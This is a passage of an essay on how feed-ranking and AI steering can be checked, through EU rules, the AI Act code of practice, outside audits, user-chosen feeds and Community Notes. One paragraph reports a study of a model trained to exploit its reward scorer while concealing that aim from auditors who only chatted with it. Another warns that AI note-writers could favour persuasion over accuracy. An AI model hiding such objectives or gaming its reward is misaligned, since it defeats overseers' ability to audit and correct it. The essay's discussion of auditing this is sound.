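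TikTok called several of the Commission's claims fundamentally inaccurate, and it can still contest the finding or offer changes. The Commission had now accused TikTok of breaking EU rules five times without fining it, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026). Critics call the Commission slow, but it says that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines.

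None of these decisions establishes that a platform steered users politically. When a journalist asked about radicalisation, an official said the TikTok investigation had focused on mental health because the evidence was strongest there. In December 2026, the Commission was still investigating the visibility of political content on Facebook and Instagram as part of a case it opened in April 2024.

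The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* describes binding promises Meta has made about appeals. People whose posts Meta removes or demotes will be able to explain their objection and attach up to three files. This would help Amina if a moderator had wrongly demoted her notice as spam, but not if the ranking model had given it a low score, because then there would be no moderation decision to appeal.

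So the act has made companies change some procedures. It hasn't yet produced a public before-and-after measurement showing that a feed steers people less.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

Language models come under a different EU law, the AI Act. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models and names four risks that developers must always assess: attacks with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

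The code defines harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For each risk, the developer must decide beforehand what level is unacceptable, test the model, add safeguards and report to the Commission's AI Office. The developer must usually also bring in outside evaluators, and must keep watching for serious incidents after release.

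The code is the only measure discussed here that aims directly at loss of control. It covers less misuse than it appears to. An assistant can leave the date of Amina's meeting out of its summaries without persuading or targeting anybody. Most feed-ranking models fall outside the code because they are not general-purpose, and if someone loses their audience across four companies' products, the loss might not appear in any one model's report.

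Companies also set their own risk thresholds and do much of the testing, but outside evaluators and the AI Office can challenge their judgement. The public can't easily tell whether they have done so, because the full reports go to the AI Office and developers have to publish summaries at most. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter, although the AI Act binds both.

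### What outside audits can find

Without a company's help, auditors can run automated accounts, collect feeds from volunteers or compare the reach of paired posts. These methods work best on large effects. Suppose a movement publishes posts with and without its name, and audiences vary so much that their standard deviation equals the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a cut of size d at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

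n = 15.7 / d²

posts of each kind. That is 63 posts if the network halves the movement's audience, but about 1,570 if it removes a tenth. An account that published 3,000 posts to find out might well look like spam.

A company can study its own algorithm far better than outsiders can. When Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, it kept a random group of users on a chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022) used this group of nearly two million daily active accounts to show that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries, though they could not explain why. A permanent comparison group would let an auditor notice both misuse and unintended steering, but the Digital Services Act doesn't expressly require one.

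Auditors who rely on a company's data inherit its mistakes. In 2021, Facebook admitted that data it had given researchers left out about half of its American users. A researcher in Italy noticed the error only because the figures did not match a report that Facebook had published.

The act's yearly audits have their own weaknesses. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, although the act bars that firm from selling it related services at the same time. And if X released a new version of its ranking every four weeks, as Musk promised, it would go through 13 versions between one audit and the next.

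Chatbots are easier to test, but a hidden aim may not show in their answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The study covered only one model and four teams, but it suggests that auditors looking for loss of control need to do more than converse with a model. Developers object that giving auditors more access would expose trade secrets and users' data. Having auditors work on the company's premises under a duty of confidentiality would answer much of that objection, but the public would have to take the auditors' word for what they found.

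Auditors need legal protection as well. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had studied hate speech on the platform, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2024. After the EU fined X, the US State Department announced sanctions on five Europeans, including the Center's head, Imran Ahmed, and the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton.

### Feeds that users choose for themselves

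Users can also correct a feed by replacing whoever ranks it. On Bluesky, a social network similar to X, people outside the company can create their own feeds. When a user opens one, Bluesky's servers request a list of posts from its operator, then fetch and display those posts. A user who suspects the operator of hiding something can switch to another feed without leaving the network.

Bluesky runs on an open protocol, a published set of rules that other companies' software can follow. Users can move their posts and the list of accounts they follow to a different host, and keep their followers. On a conventional network, people stay partly because they would lose touch with contacts who didn't move with them, and Bluesky's design removes much of that problem. Utah passed a law in 2025 that requires social media companies to make contacts portable in a similar way.

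A case from Turkey gives some evidence that the design limits misuse. In April 2025, Bluesky restricted access there to 72 accounts after requests from the authorities. It applied the restrictions through its own app, so people could still see some of the accounts through other developers' apps built on the protocol. But most people use the official app, and a government could also pressure the other developers. Users can move their accounts to another host, but Bluesky still hosts most of them.

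There is much less evidence that choosing feeds helps people notice steering. Judging by TikTok's 0.2%, few people would switch feeds, though an unpersonalised feed is less attractive than one made by, say, a local newspaper. Those who do choose may pick feeds that agree with them. In Burton's miniature network, people liked the feed that left them most polarised.

Another worry is that common knowledge becomes harder to create if everyone has a different feed. A shared feed could make it easier. If 3,000 residents subscribed to a "Town notices" feed that showed everybody the same posts, each would know what the others could see. The feed's operator would have a good deal of power over the town, but residents could replace the operator and keep their connections to one another.

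### Community Notes

Community Notes leaves the feed alone and adds corrections to it. Volunteers on X write notes about misleading posts, other volunteers rate them, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. It is the largest working example of the idea behind bridging ranking. In simplified form, the software predicts each rating as

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

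where 1 means helpful and 0 unhelpful. It learns viewpoints from patterns in past ratings, without asking about anyone's politics. The last term absorbs support that comes from one side, so only the remaining support counts as helpfulness.

Suppose the average rating is 0.3 and raters are equally generous, with 80% in a camp whose viewpoint is +1 and the rest in a camp at −1. In the larger camp, 95% like note A, but only 15% do in the smaller one, while 75% of each camp like note B. Note A would win a simple vote by 79% to 75%. In this example, the formula's helpfulness score is the midpoint between the two camps' approval rates minus the average rating, which gives 0.55 − 0.3 = 0.25 for note A and 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 for note B. X's published threshold is about 0.40, so readers would see only note B.

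*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found that a post got about 46% fewer reposts after a note was attached than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%. The ratio of these figures suggests that roughly three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note arrived. A note attached from the start with the same effect would lower R, the average number of further reposts each repost leads to, from 1.2 to about 0.65, which is too low for a large cascade.

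Chuai and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no evidence that introducing Community Notes had reduced engagement with misleading posts, and suggested that the notes came too late.

In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report that for 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, no note won enough support from both sides to appear. They had a language model combine the proposed notes into new ones and used a second model to pick those that a varied group would probably like. Participants preferred the result to the best existing note 75% of the time. The method resembles the Habermas Machine and shares its weakness that people can approve of something false.

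In July 2025, X began letting AI systems submit Community Notes, with people still rating them. AI can write a note within minutes, but people need time to rate it. If a note needs 50 ratings and volunteers give 100,000 a day, they can finish rating only 2,000 notes a day, however many AI writes. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom work on Community Notes at X, warn that AI writers could overwhelm the raters or learn to be persuasive rather than accurate.

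Notes work best against false claims, including those spread by swarms of fake accounts, although a swarm could over time train its accounts to rate like members of both camps. Notes also offer some protection against X's owner, Elon Musk, because X publishes the ratings and the scoring code, which lets outsiders recalculate which notes should appear. In February 2025, after notes had contradicted claims about President Zelensky's popularity in Ukraine, Musk said that governments and the media were gaming the system and that he would fix it. Anyone can check whether a later change to the published code favours one side. But notes attach to posts, so they can't reveal what the feed has hidden.

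### Who corrects the regulator

The US government considers the Digital Services Act a tool of censorship. In September 2026, it asked to join X's appeal against the fine, accusing the Commission of overreach against American companies. Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* reports that a Commission spokesman replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to protect its citizens by law and was ready to defend its evidence in court. The fine is a poor example of censorship, since it did not require X to remove any opinions.

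Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets the Commission require large platforms to act in a crisis that seriously threatens public security or health. National regulators must first recommend this, the requirement lasts three months unless extended, and the companies choose the measures. Even with these safeguards, a government that wanted to suppress a protest movement would find such a power useful, because it could call the movement a threat to security.

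In a drastic correction, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, two days before the run-off. Intelligence documents had described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the first-round winner, Călin Georgescu, but they did not measure how many votes it had changed. It was therefore unclear whether the court had stopped a successful manipulation or discarded a valid vote. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, later wrote that a court should not annul an election solely on classified intelligence.

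Dividing control hinders repairs as well as abuses, as competition among owners does. If four companies decide independently, and each has a 50% chance of obeying an improper order to hide a movement, all four will obey only about 6% of the time. But if a harmless repair needs all four, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing to it, they will all agree only about 41% of the time. An authority that could compel them would raise both figures to 100%.

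Some powers are safer to centralise than others. An order to stop using viewing time applies to a movement and its opponents alike, though it may not affect them equally. An order to demote "divisive" posts requires an official to decide which posts are divisive. A regulator could also be allowed to make companies reveal the effects of their systems, but not to choose those effects. In the case of the audience that shrank by a third across four systems, it could order the companies to run the joint experiment needed to find the cause and publish the results, but not to restore the audience. The companies might then do nothing, but the movement would at least know where its readers had gone and could ask them to switch.
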